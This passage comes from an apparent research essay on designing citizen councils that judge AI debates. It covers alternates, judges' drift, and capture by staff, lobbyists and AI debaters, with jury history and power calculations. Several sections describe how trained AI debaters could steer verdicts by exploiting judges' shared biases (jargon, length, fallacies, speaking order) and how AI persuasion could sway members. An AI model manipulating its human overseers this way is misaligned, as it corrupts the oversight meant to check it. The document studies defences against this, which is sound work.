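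The organisers recruited 24 of the 53 replacements before the February 2017 meeting and another 13 after the November 2017 meeting, when the assembly had finished with climate change. Members may find it natural to leave when a subject ends. Between February and April 2017 the chair refused to replace anyone, because members had already worked through much complex material on abortion and only two weekends remained. A debate council would seldom face that problem, since a newcomer can judge the next debate without having heard earlier ones.

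### Choosing alternates

The company recruiting for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly was contracted to find 99 substitutes as well as 99 members, but it kept looking for replacements as people left. Over Christmas 2017, recruiters signed up seven people without following the agreed method. According to the Assembly's *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*, the company carried out an extensive audit after this was discovered. By then all seven had voted at the January weekend, and they took no further part. For the next assembly, organisers developed a single sampling frame for both members and substitutes, so a rushed replacement at least need not come from a different source.

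A panel needs enough alternates, and they must be suitable replacements for the people who drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines dropout in 22 Canadian assemblies and three American ones. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without settled housing and those with the least education left at disproportionately high rates. Some organisers select a complete duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add seats for groups that, from experience, they expect to lose.

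A scaled-down copy of the panel makes a poor reserve when some groups drop out more often than others. For example, a 24-member panel might have eight members under 35, each with a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, and 16 older members, each with a 5 per cent chance. If the organisers keep six alternates in the same proportions, two young and four older, they will run out of one kind or the other about 20 per cent of the time. With four young alternates and two older ones, the risk is about 5 per cent.

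Real panels have quotas on several characteristics at once, so the best alternates are hard to choose by hand. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then have a computer simulate many possible sets of dropouts. The computer picks the alternates who would bring the panel closest to its quotas on average across those simulations. On data from real assemblies, this method gave better representation than the usual methods and used fewer alternates.

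A small mistake in the estimated dropout rates can lead to a very poor choice of alternates if the program counts only whether the panel meets every quota. If it instead adds up how far the panel is from each quota, the harm grows only in proportion to the mistake. Assos and colleagues admit that their own data were far from ideal for estimating dropout, so a new debate programme should use the second measure.

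They assume that people drop out independently, which is reasonable before strangers meet for the first time. It is less reasonable for a council, where two friends may leave together or several members may lose interest after the same run of dull debates. Council alternates might also have to wait a year and could lose interest. It would be more practical to keep a list of willing people from the latest lottery, refresh it at every intake, and replace anyone who leaves with the person on the list who best restores the quotas. One-off panels bring in 288 people a year in the example, so the organisers would soon have their own dropout records and could use them to choose each month's alternates.

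## How judges' standards shift during service, and how to measure it

Quotas and well-chosen alternates keep the right mix of people on a council, but they don't stop members' standards from changing. A council that matched the public when its members joined could be much more permissive a year later, even if nobody had left.

Professionalisation is when lay members take on the outlook, habits and interests of office-holders. Drift is a change in their verdicts that the public hasn't shared. Either can happen without the other. A member may start to talk like an official but still vote as she always did, and a tired member may vote differently without feeling any loyalty to the institution.

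Debate experiments have been too short to show either change, so the closest evidence comes from jurors, examiners and survey respondents who repeat a task. The figures below on detecting drift are calculations.

### The pull of earlier verdicts

Researchers have generally expected jury service to make people more willing to convict. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 45 years of research and found seven studies of the question. In one, Dillehay and Nietzel (1985) examined 175 criminal trials and found that juries with more experienced members returned harsher verdicts. The correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Werner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 in 206 trials, which accounts for less than 1 per cent. Both studies relied on court records, so part of the link may come from the way lawyers chose jurors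 for particular cases.

Experiments with mock juries avoid that problem, but their results conflict. Nagao and Davis (1980) had juries decide a rape case and a vandalism case in either order. Deciding the other case first made jurors less likely to vote for conviction in the rape case and more likely to in the vandalism case. Kerr (1981) gave juries nine armed robberies in a row and found that experience made no difference. Kerr, Harmon and Graves (1982) found that in 40 real trials with evenly balanced evidence, juries convicted less often when their experienced members had previously seen an especially strong prosecution, apparently because the new evidence looked weak by comparison.

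Service therefore didn't simply make jurors harsher. What they had seen before seems to have mattered more than how long they had served.

Juries at London's Old Bailey in the eighteenth century had a workload closer to a debate council's. *Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 of these juries between 1751 and 1808. Each jury decided an average of about 42 trials, one after another. Juries convicted 69 per cent of defendants whose case followed a conviction and 59 per cent of those whose case followed an acquittal. The order of cases was close to random in the features the researchers could check, such as the type of offence and the defendant's sex. They compared verdicts within the same jury, allowed for those features, and estimated that one guilty verdict raised the chance of another by 6.7 to 14.1 per cent.

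The effect came from the case immediately before, mainly when the two cases were similar. Bindler and Hjalmarsson think the juries were probably trying to be consistent, though a grim case may also have affected the jurors' mood. More experienced juries showed the same effect.

Such a brief influence could not push a council steadily in one direction for 18 months. If a verdict shifts the next one by ten points and has no other effect, it shifts the one after that by one point. The order of cases could matter much more when verdicts settle rules, because members continue to see a written rule. Members who decide the climbing case first may feel bound to give the free diver the same answer, but both answers might be different if they decide the diver's case first.

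Debate judges could also react in the opposite way, as in the 40 balanced trials. After a debate about a climb that kills one person in three, a dive that kills one in fifty may seem tame. At least when members vote privately, organisers can deal with both effects by giving each member the debates in a different random order, so that the council as a whole has no common sequence to react to.

Jurors, like judges of value debates, aren't told afterwards whether they were right. But the trial judge instructs jurors on the law and the standard of proof, which limits how far their own standards can shift. Nobody gives a debate council an equivalent instruction about how much a climber's freedom should count.

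### What newcomers learn from veterans

Newcomers can quickly pick up a council's shared norms, such as putting the burden of proof on refusal. Kassin and Juhnke (1983), another study in Devine and colleagues' review, varied the proportion of experienced jurors on mock juries. Inexperienced jurors were more likely to change their votes when most of their fellow jurors had served before.

On a 24-member council that replaces eight members at a time, each group of newcomers joins 16 veterans. Suppose the public is evenly split over the climb, and so are the eight newcomers, but 12 of the 16 veterans favour helping. Discussion then starts with 16 members in favour of helping and eight against. Devine and colleagues report that the side with a majority on a jury's first vote wins about 90 per cent of the time. Much of this is because the larger side has more people to persuade others, but the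 newcomers' views would still have little effect on the result.

Unlike many juries, a debate council needn't be unanimous, so its minority would face less pressure to give in. Members should still record a private vote before they discuss a debate. Otherwise the organisers can't tell whether newcomers agreed with the veterans from the start or adopted their view later, and they lose the best evidence of how the council's norms spread.

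Members may also begin to identify with the institution they serve. *Better by design* (2022), a chapter in Davies, Wetherell and Barnett's study of the NICE Citizens Council, reports that ten members, chosen by lot, had left by the fourth meeting in May 2004. NICE hoped that replacing them would stop members from becoming institutionalised and losing their ordinary common sense as they learned more about health debates. It had this concern even though the council was due to meet for only three days twice a year, according to a BMJ report from before the council began. The chapter's summary gives NICE's reason for replacing members but no measurement of how institutionalised they had become.

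A member who comes to identify with the developer might care more about whether a rule is convenient for it. She has met the staff and knows that a vague rule causes them trouble, so she begins to favour the side with the tidier answer. She may well be right that tidy rules work better, but the lottery did not choose her to represent the developer's engineers.

Her verdicts alone would not reveal this reason. Organisers could ask council members and newly recruited judges to explain their votes in a few sentences, then have readers who don't know who wrote each explanation count how often it appeals to the developer's workload or the council's past decisions. If council members made these appeals much more often than new judges, that would be a sign of professionalisation, even if their votes had not changed.

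### Examiners whose strictness changes

Examiners offer better evidence than jurors because researchers can have the same work scored early and late in a sequence. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* used scores from a practical exam in which medical students perform tasks in front of examiners. Some examiners saw video recordings of particular performances early in the sequence, and others saw the same recordings late. Examiners scored the recordings 1.3 points (6.2 per cent) lower when they came late, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

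The ordinary scores showed no significant trend over the exam and would have hidden the change, because they reflected differences among the students as well as the examiners. Similarly, if the council votes for freedom more often in its second year, the debates may have become easier for that side. The study found no evidence that a good performance makes the next one look worse, so contrast with earlier cases probably doesn't explain the change. Fatigue might, or the examiners might have formed a stricter idea of good work as they saw more of it.

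Changes in judges' standards within a day need different remedies from changes over months. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguishes between an examiner gradually departing from the agreed criteria within one session and applying them differently in another. If debate judges become harsher by late afternoon and recover by the next morning, shorter meetings should help, but they would do little about a habit that lasts from one month to the next.

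Individual examiners are hard to predict over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of examiners who marked the writing paper of a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Individuals' strictness and consistency were not stable, so one year's marking was a poor guide to the next. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that novices, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate overall when marking English essays, though individuals' accuracy varied over time.

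These changes may matter little if they go in different directions. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research on school tests in the United States. Markers became slightly stricter on short English answers, while essay marks became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The net effect was less than one point on tests whose scales covered 432 to 582 points. This is a scoring firm's account of research in its own field, but it is plausible that many markers' separate changes can cancel out. They are less likely to do so in a council that discusses its verdicts, since its members may all shift in the same direction.

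Examiners also have marking schemes, and supervisors can retrain them with scripts whose marks are already agreed. No such scripts exist for contested value questions. Organisers also couldn't measure a member's lean once and adjust her votes from then on. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested corrections for examiners' strictness in a US medical licensing exam and found that they lost much of their usefulness over a few months. Adjusting someone's vote in a value debate would be hard to defend even if the correction were accurate, but the study is still a good reason to measure drift repeatedly rather than only once, in the first year.

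### When a change is learning

A council may have good reasons to change its mind. For example, members might hear in several debates that volunteers have died trying to rescue solo climbers, and become more willing to let the assistant refuse to help. Their views would then have moved away from the public's because they know something most people don't. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want people to change their minds in this way, and it would be a mistake to treat every such change as a fault.

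The definition compares judges with the public as it is, so this change would count as drift. To decide whether it is a problem, organisers need to know what the public would think with the same information. They can ask whether a fresh panel, given that information and enough time to consider it, would move the same way.

The organisers could draw 100 people by lot and have each judge ten debates. They would then spend a day studying and discussing the facts and arguments council members had heard most often, before judging ten matched debates. They would not meet council members or see the council's past verdicts.

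Suppose the council has moved 12 points towards letting people take risks, while the wider public hasn't moved. If the newly informed panel moves nine points in the same direction, learning probably explains most of the council's change. If the panel moves only one point, something about serving on the council probably caused most of the change. If the panel moves the other way, that is stronger evidence that the council's change did not come from the information.

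A defender of long service could object that a day can't reproduce what people learn from months of hard cases. Someone may need to see the same principle fail in five different settings before she doubts it. The organisers could extend the panel to a week or a month, but a panel that sits for long enough will develop habits of its own. So if the panel doesn't change its view, that is evidence against the council, but it doesn't prove that the council's members learned nothing.

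The test also fails if the information is slanted. If the AI debaters repeatedly exaggerated the number of rescuers who died, both the council and the panel would become more cautious, and the change would look like learning. Deliberate attempts to influence the judges could deceive both groups in the same way. People from both sides of the question should check the briefing, and someone should verify its facts.

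If the change turns out to be learning, organisers can brief every new intake or one-off panel on what the veterans learned, and would not need to keep the veterans for it. The case for long service is stronger when experienced members reach conclusions that can't be taught in a briefing, but those conclusions are also the hardest to distinguish from habit.

### Matched debates

The examiners' videos suggest a way to measure how standards change in a debate council. Organisers would write pairs of matched debates, such as one about climbing without ropes and one about diving deep without a partner. Each member would judge one debate from each pair on joining, before meeting the other members, and the second a year later.

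The second debate must raise the same conflict between freedom and safety as the first but differ enough that members don't recognise it. Using the same debate twice would be simpler, but members might remember their first verdict and repeat it to seem consistent. Both debates should include similar accident rates and equally good arguments, with any weak argument in one matched by a similarly weak one in the other.

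Organisers should store every debate as a fixed transcript. If a newer AI system argued the second debate live, it might argue better for one side, and organisers could not then tell whether a change in the votes came from the judges or from the debate.

Nobody can match two debates perfectly, so half the members should start with the climb and the other half with the dive. Suppose the dive debate is eight points more favourable to freedom. Members who began with the climb will appear to move eight points towards freedom, and those who began with the dive will appear to move eight points away from it. Averaging the two groups' changes cancels the difference between the debates and leaves any change in the members.

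This works better than measuring the match in advance. If 200 outsiders judged the climb and another 200 judged the dive, the difference between their votes would still have a standard error of five percentage points. A trial with outsiders can catch a badly matched pair, but it can't show that a good pair is exactly equal.

Outside panels are more useful for tracking the public. Each time council members take the test, a fresh group drawn by lot should judge the same debates. If members move ten points towards freedom over a year and the outside groups move six, only four of those ten points could be drift. The organisers should recruit the two outside groups in the same way, or a difference in who volunteered could be mistaken for a change in public opinion.

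At 11 minutes a debate, ten pairs would take each member about three hours and 40 minutes over a term. Members should know that the programme includes such tests, but they needn't know which debates are tests. As with the skill tests, nobody should lose a seat over the results, because members would then have a reason to hide honest changes of mind.

### What a council of 24 can show

Comparing the council with one fresh panel is the obvious test of drift and a very poor one. If opinion is evenly split, each group of 24 has the 10.2-point chance error calculated earlier, and the difference between two groups has a larger standard error:

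√(0.25/24 + 0.25/24) = 0.144, or 14.4 points

A drift of ten points would be indistinguishable from chance. Even if the council had not drifted, the two groups would differ by at least three votes nearly half the time. Enlarging the fresh panel hardly helps, because the council is still small. With 400 people on the panel, the standard error falls only to 10.5 points.

It is better to compare members with their own earlier verdicts, since each person's starting lean then drops out. Suppose that between the two halves of a matched pair, 15 per cent of members move towards freedom and 5 per cent move away from it. The net change is ten points. Its standard error is

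√[(0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²)/24] = 0.089, or 8.9 points

On a council of 24, this change would amount to about four people moving one way and one moving the other. That is weak evidence, so the organisers need more pairs. If members' changes on different pairs were unrelated, ten pairs would cut the standard error to 2.8 points.

They probably won't be unrelated. Someone who has come to value freedom more will tend to move in that direction on the climb, the dive and most other pairs. Her tenth pair then mostly repeats what her first nine revealed. If *m* is the number of pairs and ρ is the correlation between a member's changes on any two of them, the standard error becomes

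√[(0.19/24) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*]

The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Matched pairs per member | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from ten pairs to 20 barely improves the estimate, and testing more members helps much more. If 48 members each judged ten pairs, the standard error would fall to 3.8 points, lower than it could be with 24 members, however many pairs they judged.

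A council can supply those people only slowly. If it takes in eight members every six months and tests them on entry and a year later, it will have results for 24 members after two years and for 48 after three and a half. With ten pairs and a correlation of 0.3, a real ten-point change would have slightly less than an even chance of being statistically significant in the two-year results. The organisers should decide before the first test how large a change would worry them, and should not take "no significant drift" as proof that there was none.

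Subtracting the public's change adds uncertainty to the estimate of drift. Suppose 100 outsiders each judge ten debates at the first date, another 100 do so at the second, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The change between the two groups then has a standard error of 4.3 points, which raises the standard error of the drift estimate from 5.4 to about 7.

Members can also move together because they talk to each other. This matters a great deal if the organisers want to know whether long service causes drift in general, though it matters little if they only want to know whether this council has changed. One persuasive member may have moved all the others towards freedom, and another council with the same rules might have moved towards caution. Twenty-four members who influence one another therefore provide much less evidence about the general effect of long service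 than 24 people who serve separately. To find out, a developer would need to run several councils, or compare the council with a pool of judges who serve equally long but rarely meet.

### New members against veterans

In any month, newcomers and veterans on a rotating council judge the same debates. Organisers can therefore also compare the two groups' private votes without matched debates, and with almost no extra work.

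The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, has a similar structure. It interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, then interviews it for another four. People at every stage should resemble the country, but those in earlier interviews report higher unemployment than those in later ones. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that this gap had grown over time and jumped after a 1994 redesign of the survey.

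Being interviewed repeatedly may change how people answer, but Krueger and colleagues suggest that a rise in nonresponse probably contributes too. If unemployed people are harder to reach for later interviews, the estimated unemployment rate will fall even though nobody has changed their answers. Similarly, if cautious members drop out of a council more often, its veterans could look more permissive than newcomers even though nobody's standards have changed. Organisers should therefore compare the members who stay with their own entry tests and report separately how those who left had voted.

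The survey is more useful as a warning about measurement than as a prediction of what judges will do, because its respondents answer questions about their own work and don't weigh anyone's arguments. The 1994 jump suggests that a council could create a gap between intakes where none existed if it changed its voting form or instructions halfway through.

Comparing newcomers with veterans on a council gives imprecise results at first. For example, eight newcomers and 16 veterans might judge the same 60 debates over six months. If a person's votes on any two debates have a correlation of 0.3, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, mostly because one intake may happen to include more thrill-seekers than another.

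The estimate improves quickly as new intakes join. Each intake is counted once as newcomers and then, over the following year, twice as part of the veterans. An intake with unusually many thrill-seekers first makes newcomers look permissive and later makes veterans look permissive, and over a full term the two errors cancel. After six changes of membership, which take three years, the average difference between newcomers and veterans has a standard error of just under three points. This figure holds only if members complete their terms and the debates keep dividing people along roughly the same line. If the debates were about dangerous sports one year and workplace surveillance the next, an intake's errors would no longer cancel.

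This comparison can still miss a change that newcomers adopt at once. If veterans explain on the first evening that the council usually sides with freedom, and newcomers go along with it, the two groups will vote alike from the start. The organisers could then detect the change only by comparing the newcomers' first private votes with the tests they took before meeting anyone.

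## Who may influence the judges: organisers, interest groups and AI debaters

Judges' standards may also shift because someone with a stake in the verdicts is working to shift them. Lasting influence of this kind is called capture, and it needn't involve a bribe. It might begin when a friendly employee explains how much trouble refusals cause the developer, or when a climbing federation invites a council member to its annual dinner.

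The programme's staff, outside interest groups and the AI debaters could all capture the judges. Nobody appears to have studied capture in a citizen body that judges AI debates, so the evidence here comes from English juries, experiments on persuasion, one debate experiment and calculation.

### The staff who run the programme

The people who choose the questions, write the briefings, train new judges and help them when they are confused will usually work for the developer or a contractor it pays. Members of a one-off panel meet them for the first time on the day. If a briefing on solo climbing gives the death rate but omits what happens to people the assistant refuses to help, a panel member has no reason to expect more. A council member may remember that earlier briefings included both kinds of information, and can ask why this one doesn't.

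Short service makes judges more dependent on the staff, who are then the only people who remember how the programme has run, much like the permanent secretary in Ostbelgien. After a year, however, council members know the staff personally and may not want to make their work harder. They may therefore be less willing than a panel to challenge a slanted briefing, even though they are better able to do so.

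Staff may also decide who is fit to serve. Any programme has to exclude people such as the developer's employees, but staff could use the same check to remove the developer's critics. The historian E. P. Thompson described a British precedent in *Subduing the jury*, published in the London Review of Books. Official guidelines allowed the police, in exceptional cases such as serious offences with strong political motives, to check jurors' records and identify people with extreme political beliefs for removal. Thompson distinguished this vetting from jury packing, though he thought vetting might prepare for packing. He also found it very hard to establish whether packing still happened in England. Outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether a debate programme had rejected someone for a conflict of interest or for disliking AI.

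Outsiders can at least read a slanted briefing, and organisers can measure how much it affects votes. They could commission a second briefing for each debate from a group with no tie to the developer, then randomly assign each judge one of the two. Suppose 24 judges hear each of 120 debates a year, and each judge gets each briefing half the time. If a person's votes on any two debates have the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, a gap of more than about three percentage points between votes cast after one briefing and votes cast after the other would be unlikely to arise by chance. This test works for a council or for panels, provided that members vote before they discuss the debate with each other.

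### The Crown's regular jurors

English courts faced a similar problem two centuries ago. A special jury consisted of wealthier men than an ordinary one, and either side could ask for one. A court officer nominated 48 men, and each side struck out twelve. The first twelve on the remaining list who turned up heard the case. Jurors earned a guinea for each case and might hear several in a day. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries*, argued that this system had turned a check on the government into a paid corps of regulars. He wrote the book in 1809, but his friend Samuel Romilly warned him that it would bring a prosecution, and it didn't go on sale until 1821.

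His main evidence came from the Court of Exchequer, where the Crown pursued unpaid taxes. In April 1808 Sir Richard Phillips, a sheriff of London and Middlesex, complained to the court's chief judge that its special juries had contained nearly the same people for years. He added that the Crown's solicitor could say during the selection who would and would not attend. The judge, Sir Archibald Macdonald, replied that he had seen no harm in the system in over 24 years. He thought experienced jurors were useful because revenue cases depended on complicated manufacturing processes, and explaining these to a new jury each time risked hasty and mistaken verdicts.

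Macdonald's defence is close to the modern case for a standing council. Bentham answered that a competent judge could explain a manufacturing process within a single trial. He also objected that most English law was harder to understand than the rules on manufactures, so the same reasoning would justify permanent jurors everywhere, including in trials of the government's critics for libel. If revenue cases did need a permanent board, he argued, Parliament should create one openly and not call it a jury.

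Bentham thought the regulars obeyed mainly because they feared losing the work. The officer could leave a juror who displeased the Crown off the next list instead of dismissing him, and nobody could prove why. Familiarity also helped keep the jurors obedient. Bentham wrote that once a judge had won over the leading juror with a friendly look, the others would follow.

The evidence of outright bribery was weaker. Samuel Whitbread told the House of Commons in 1809 he had been told that special jurors received two guineas for a verdict in the Crown's favour and one for a verdict against it. The Attorney General denied that this had happened within his memory, but believed it sometimes had in the Exchequer many years before. Another member, Marryat, said that he had found against the Crown himself and kept his place on the lists. Bentham replied that ministers didn't care about most revenue verdicts,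 so they had no reason to punish him. That may be true, but then only a small number of political trials support the charge.

Bentham was also campaigning, and according to *Utility and Democracy*, a history of his political thought, the idea of "sinister interest" had shaped his view of politics since about 1804, so he was ready to find it in the courts. Special juries did often convict in libel cases, but their members came from a narrow, prosperous part of society and may have disliked radical pamphlets without any prompting. Special juries also sometimes acquitted, as in December 1817, when they cleared the publisher William Hone on three successive days over his political parodies of religious texts.

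Regular jurors had also been useful elsewhere. Lord Mansfield, chief justice of the King's Bench from 1756 to 1788, relied on a group of London merchants who sat repeatedly as jurors in commercial cases. According to John Campbell's Victorian biography, he invited them to dinner. Legal historians such as James Oldham have linked these juries to the growth of English commercial law. Long service and friendship with the judge alarmed Bentham, and these jurors had both, but the parties were usually merchants too, and neither side controlled the jury list.

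Permanence therefore seems to have been most dangerous when one party could influence who served. Hansard for 28 May 1823 records a petition from John Hunt, a newspaper owner whom the Attorney General had prosecuted for libel two years earlier. Hunt noted that an official, the master of the Crown Office, had nominated the 48 candidates for his jury. In 1825 Parliament replaced nomination with a ballot.

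A council drawn by lot for a single fixed term avoids Bentham's main objection, because nobody can quietly drop a member. A pool from which judges are drawn for each debate is more vulnerable to this. Suppose the organisers draw 24 of 240 judges for each of ten debates a month. About ten judges will go three months without a call by chance alone, so staff could stop calling an awkward judge and attribute the gap to chance. To rule this out, the organisers would have to announce the selection method in advance and let outsiders rerun each draw.

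### Interest groups and known names

To influence the judges, an outside group needs to know who they are and have time to reach them. It is unlikely to manage either with a panel that meets for one afternoon. Owen and Smith worried that lobbyists would discover which members of a small chamber mattered most, but on a council of 24, lobbyists would have reason to get to know every member.

A few reliable members can change how often a council favours one side. If the public is evenly split on a question, a 25-seat council will favour a given side half the time. If a gambling company can count on three of the members, its side will win about 74 per cent of such votes. The company would have to win over 29 people in a pool of 240 to have three reliable votes, on average, on a 25-seat panel drawn from that pool.

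Courting known members once required lobbyists, but AI systems could now do much of this work cheaply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change others' minds by text. After a conversation with an AI system about British policy, which typically lasted 14 minutes, people's agreement with the position it argued for rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, were 4.6 points less effective, even though they had helped to choose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. Eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, did not close the gap. AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

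These were one-sided conversations, whereas AI debate gives each side an equally capable advocate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's answers improved after two copies of the same model had argued. The persuasion results are more relevant to what council members do between meetings. A member might go home and ask the developer's own chatbot about solo climbing, even though the developer has a stake in the verdict. Such private conversations could happen many times over 18 months.

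Hackenburg and colleagues' main results come from ratings people gave straight after the conversation, so they don't show how long the influence would last. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so what members learn on the council might protect them a little.

The organisers could seldom tell from votes alone that a group had captured a few members. If three of 24 members went from backing the gambling company half the time to always backing it, the council's average would move by about six percentage points. The standard error of a test with ten matched pairs was 5.4 points, so the organisers would probably miss the change. They could look for a shift in a few members on one subject, which would distinguish capture from general drift. But a member who had sincerely changed her mind about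 gambling would produce the same pattern, so records of contacts and payments are better evidence.

### Debaters and the weaknesses judges share

AI debaters are meant to influence judges, so the concern is whether they use reasons or tricks. Training an AI system against a fixed judge tends to concentrate the system's mistakes where that judge is least likely to catch them. The UK AI Security Institute raises this danger about AI systems that do alignment research.

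Debaters have much longer to learn the particular weaknesses of a standing council than those of a one-off panel. But replacing the judges doesn't help with weaknesses that most people share, such as being impressed by long or technical answers, because the next panel will have them too.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested some of these shared weaknesses in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI systems argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices: organising the argument around the opening facts to exploit first impressions, relying on a logical fallacy, using professional-sounding jargon, or writing more. The side with the device was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 369 participants in the analysis read one debate and picked the culprit.

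Sixty-seven per cent of participants chose the first speaker when that speaker used a device, compared with 50 per cent when the second speaker used one. Half of that difference, or 8.6 points, is the estimated shift towards whichever side uses the device (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, so the study can't show which of them works.

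The shift might be smaller in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, which removed the main protection that debate offers, the opponent's chance to expose the fallacy or the jargon. However, the systems were told to use a device and had not learned from past verdicts which ones worked, so practised debaters might sway judges more.

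Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. That gap was larger than the effect of any device. But each story kept the same speaking order, and accuracy varied from 29 to 72 per cent between stories, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier.

The design also suits contested value questions because it measures influence without needing a right answer. Organisers could give half the judges a version of the climbing debate in which the climber's side uses jargon, and the other half a version in which the opposing side does. If the two groups' votes differ by more than chance would explain, the jargon changed some votes.

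In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help when their members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, he says, but can amplify a bias that the members share. If 25 jurors judge a factual question independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time. If a misleading tactic cuts each juror's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 15 per cent of the time, less often than a single juror.

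Errors can also be correlated because jurors copy one another. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's combined error:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

If the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.3, then 25 judges reduce chance error only about as much as three independent judges would, and adding more hardly helps. In one study, the best panel of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Council members' errors are probably more correlated than those of a new panel, because council members have had the same training and heard the same discussions.

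Changing the rules of debate might help with some errors. Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes a protocol that tolerates a small fraction of mistaken human judgements, even if nobody knows which ones they are. It is still unclear which set of questions that fraction should be measured over. The protocol would also do little about a weakness that affects most debates, such as a general preference for longer answers.

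### Whether experience protects judges

A supporter of long service might reply that debaters reuse their tricks, so someone who has judged a hundred debates should recognise them. One result from Liu and colleagues fits this view. After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. Those who correctly named the side with the device had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. But some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

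Less encouragingly, people in the study who reported more experience of judging debates were no better at resisting the devices, and familiarity with the particular device made no difference. Suspicion was also a poor guide, as 55 per cent of participants reported noticing bias in the rewritten debates and 49 per cent reported it in the debates without a device. However, experience was self-reported, and each participant judged only one main debate, so nobody saw a device repeated. Council members who had seen the same device five times might resist it better, though the debaters might have switched to another by then.

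A direct test could use the same design, with experienced judges and newcomers reading the same value debates. Half of each group would see the device on one side of the debate, and the other half would see it on the other side. If devices move newcomers by 8.6 points and experience halves that effect, the organisers would need about 2,100 verdicts from each group, or ten verdicts each from 210 people, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. One council of 24 is far too small, so they would have to combine several councils or use a judge pool.

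Some of the debates should use persuasive devices that the veteran judges have never seen. If veterans resist only the familiar ones, a page of warnings might protect newcomers as well as experience does. The organisers should also include debates in which one side has a good reason to make longer arguments or use more technical language, because judges who have learned to distrust length and jargon might penalise that side unfairly.

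### Defences and their costs

Bentham wanted neither side to know its jurors in advance. He pointed out that a predictable rotation does not achieve this. If officials summon 48 people at a time in alphabetical order, anyone can work out who comes next. He suggested having more people attend than each case needed and drawing twelve names from a box immediately before the trial. The drawback was that many people would turn up and not serve.

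Online judging leaves fewer judges idle. If 48 judges log on together, the organisers can split them at random between two debates. An outsider who has won over one judge then has only an even chance that she will be assigned to the debate they want to influence. A 24-member council that hears every debate together would have to double in size to do this.

The organisers could also keep judges' names secret during their service, which is much easier for an afternoon than for 18 months. If an outsider has a 1 per cent chance each month of identifying any given council member, the chance that at least one of the 24 will be identified within a year is 94 per cent. Secrecy also prevents the public from checking that the lottery was honest and that no member works for an interested company. An independent auditor could make those checks instead, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

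Neither the debaters nor the people who train them should see how individual judges have voted. Someone independent would then have to test for drift, because the developer's researchers would no longer have the data to do it. Whether to publish the judges' written reasons is a harder choice. The public needs them when a verdict settles a rule, but debaters can also learn from them what persuades the judges. The organisers could publish one statement for the whole group and withhold individual notes. Even so, the developer needs the verdicts for training, and over hundreds of debates the vote totals will reveal something about a small council.

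Random speaking order has almost no drawbacks, and equal word limits have few if they are generous. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI systems to about 50 words a reply and a human writing speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. A limit that tight would exclude much of what judges need to hear about the climb, but a looser one would still prevent a side from winning just by saying more.

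A contact register would list each time anyone approached a judge about the subject of a debate. It should include approaches by staff as well as outsiders, and judges should also record their own conversations with chatbots on the subject. The register depends on honesty, and members may find it absurd to report a casual chat with a friend about the subject. It is still worth having on a council, because it is much easier for an auditor to prove that a member failed to report a dinner than to prove that the dinner changed her vote. For a panel that sits for two hours, a signed declaration at the start should be enough.

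One-off panels have the most to gain from separate control of questions and briefings. If former judges choose the questions, as in Ostbelgien, they could also oversee the briefings, with their own adviser. That would take longer and cost more than using the developer's staff, and the former judges would need outside experts, who may have their own interests. A mountain rescue charity could write an excellent briefing about solo climbing and still have a firm opinion on whether an AI assistant should help. When both sides check a draft, the former judges could show the panel any objections they rejected.

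## Choosing a design for a given workload

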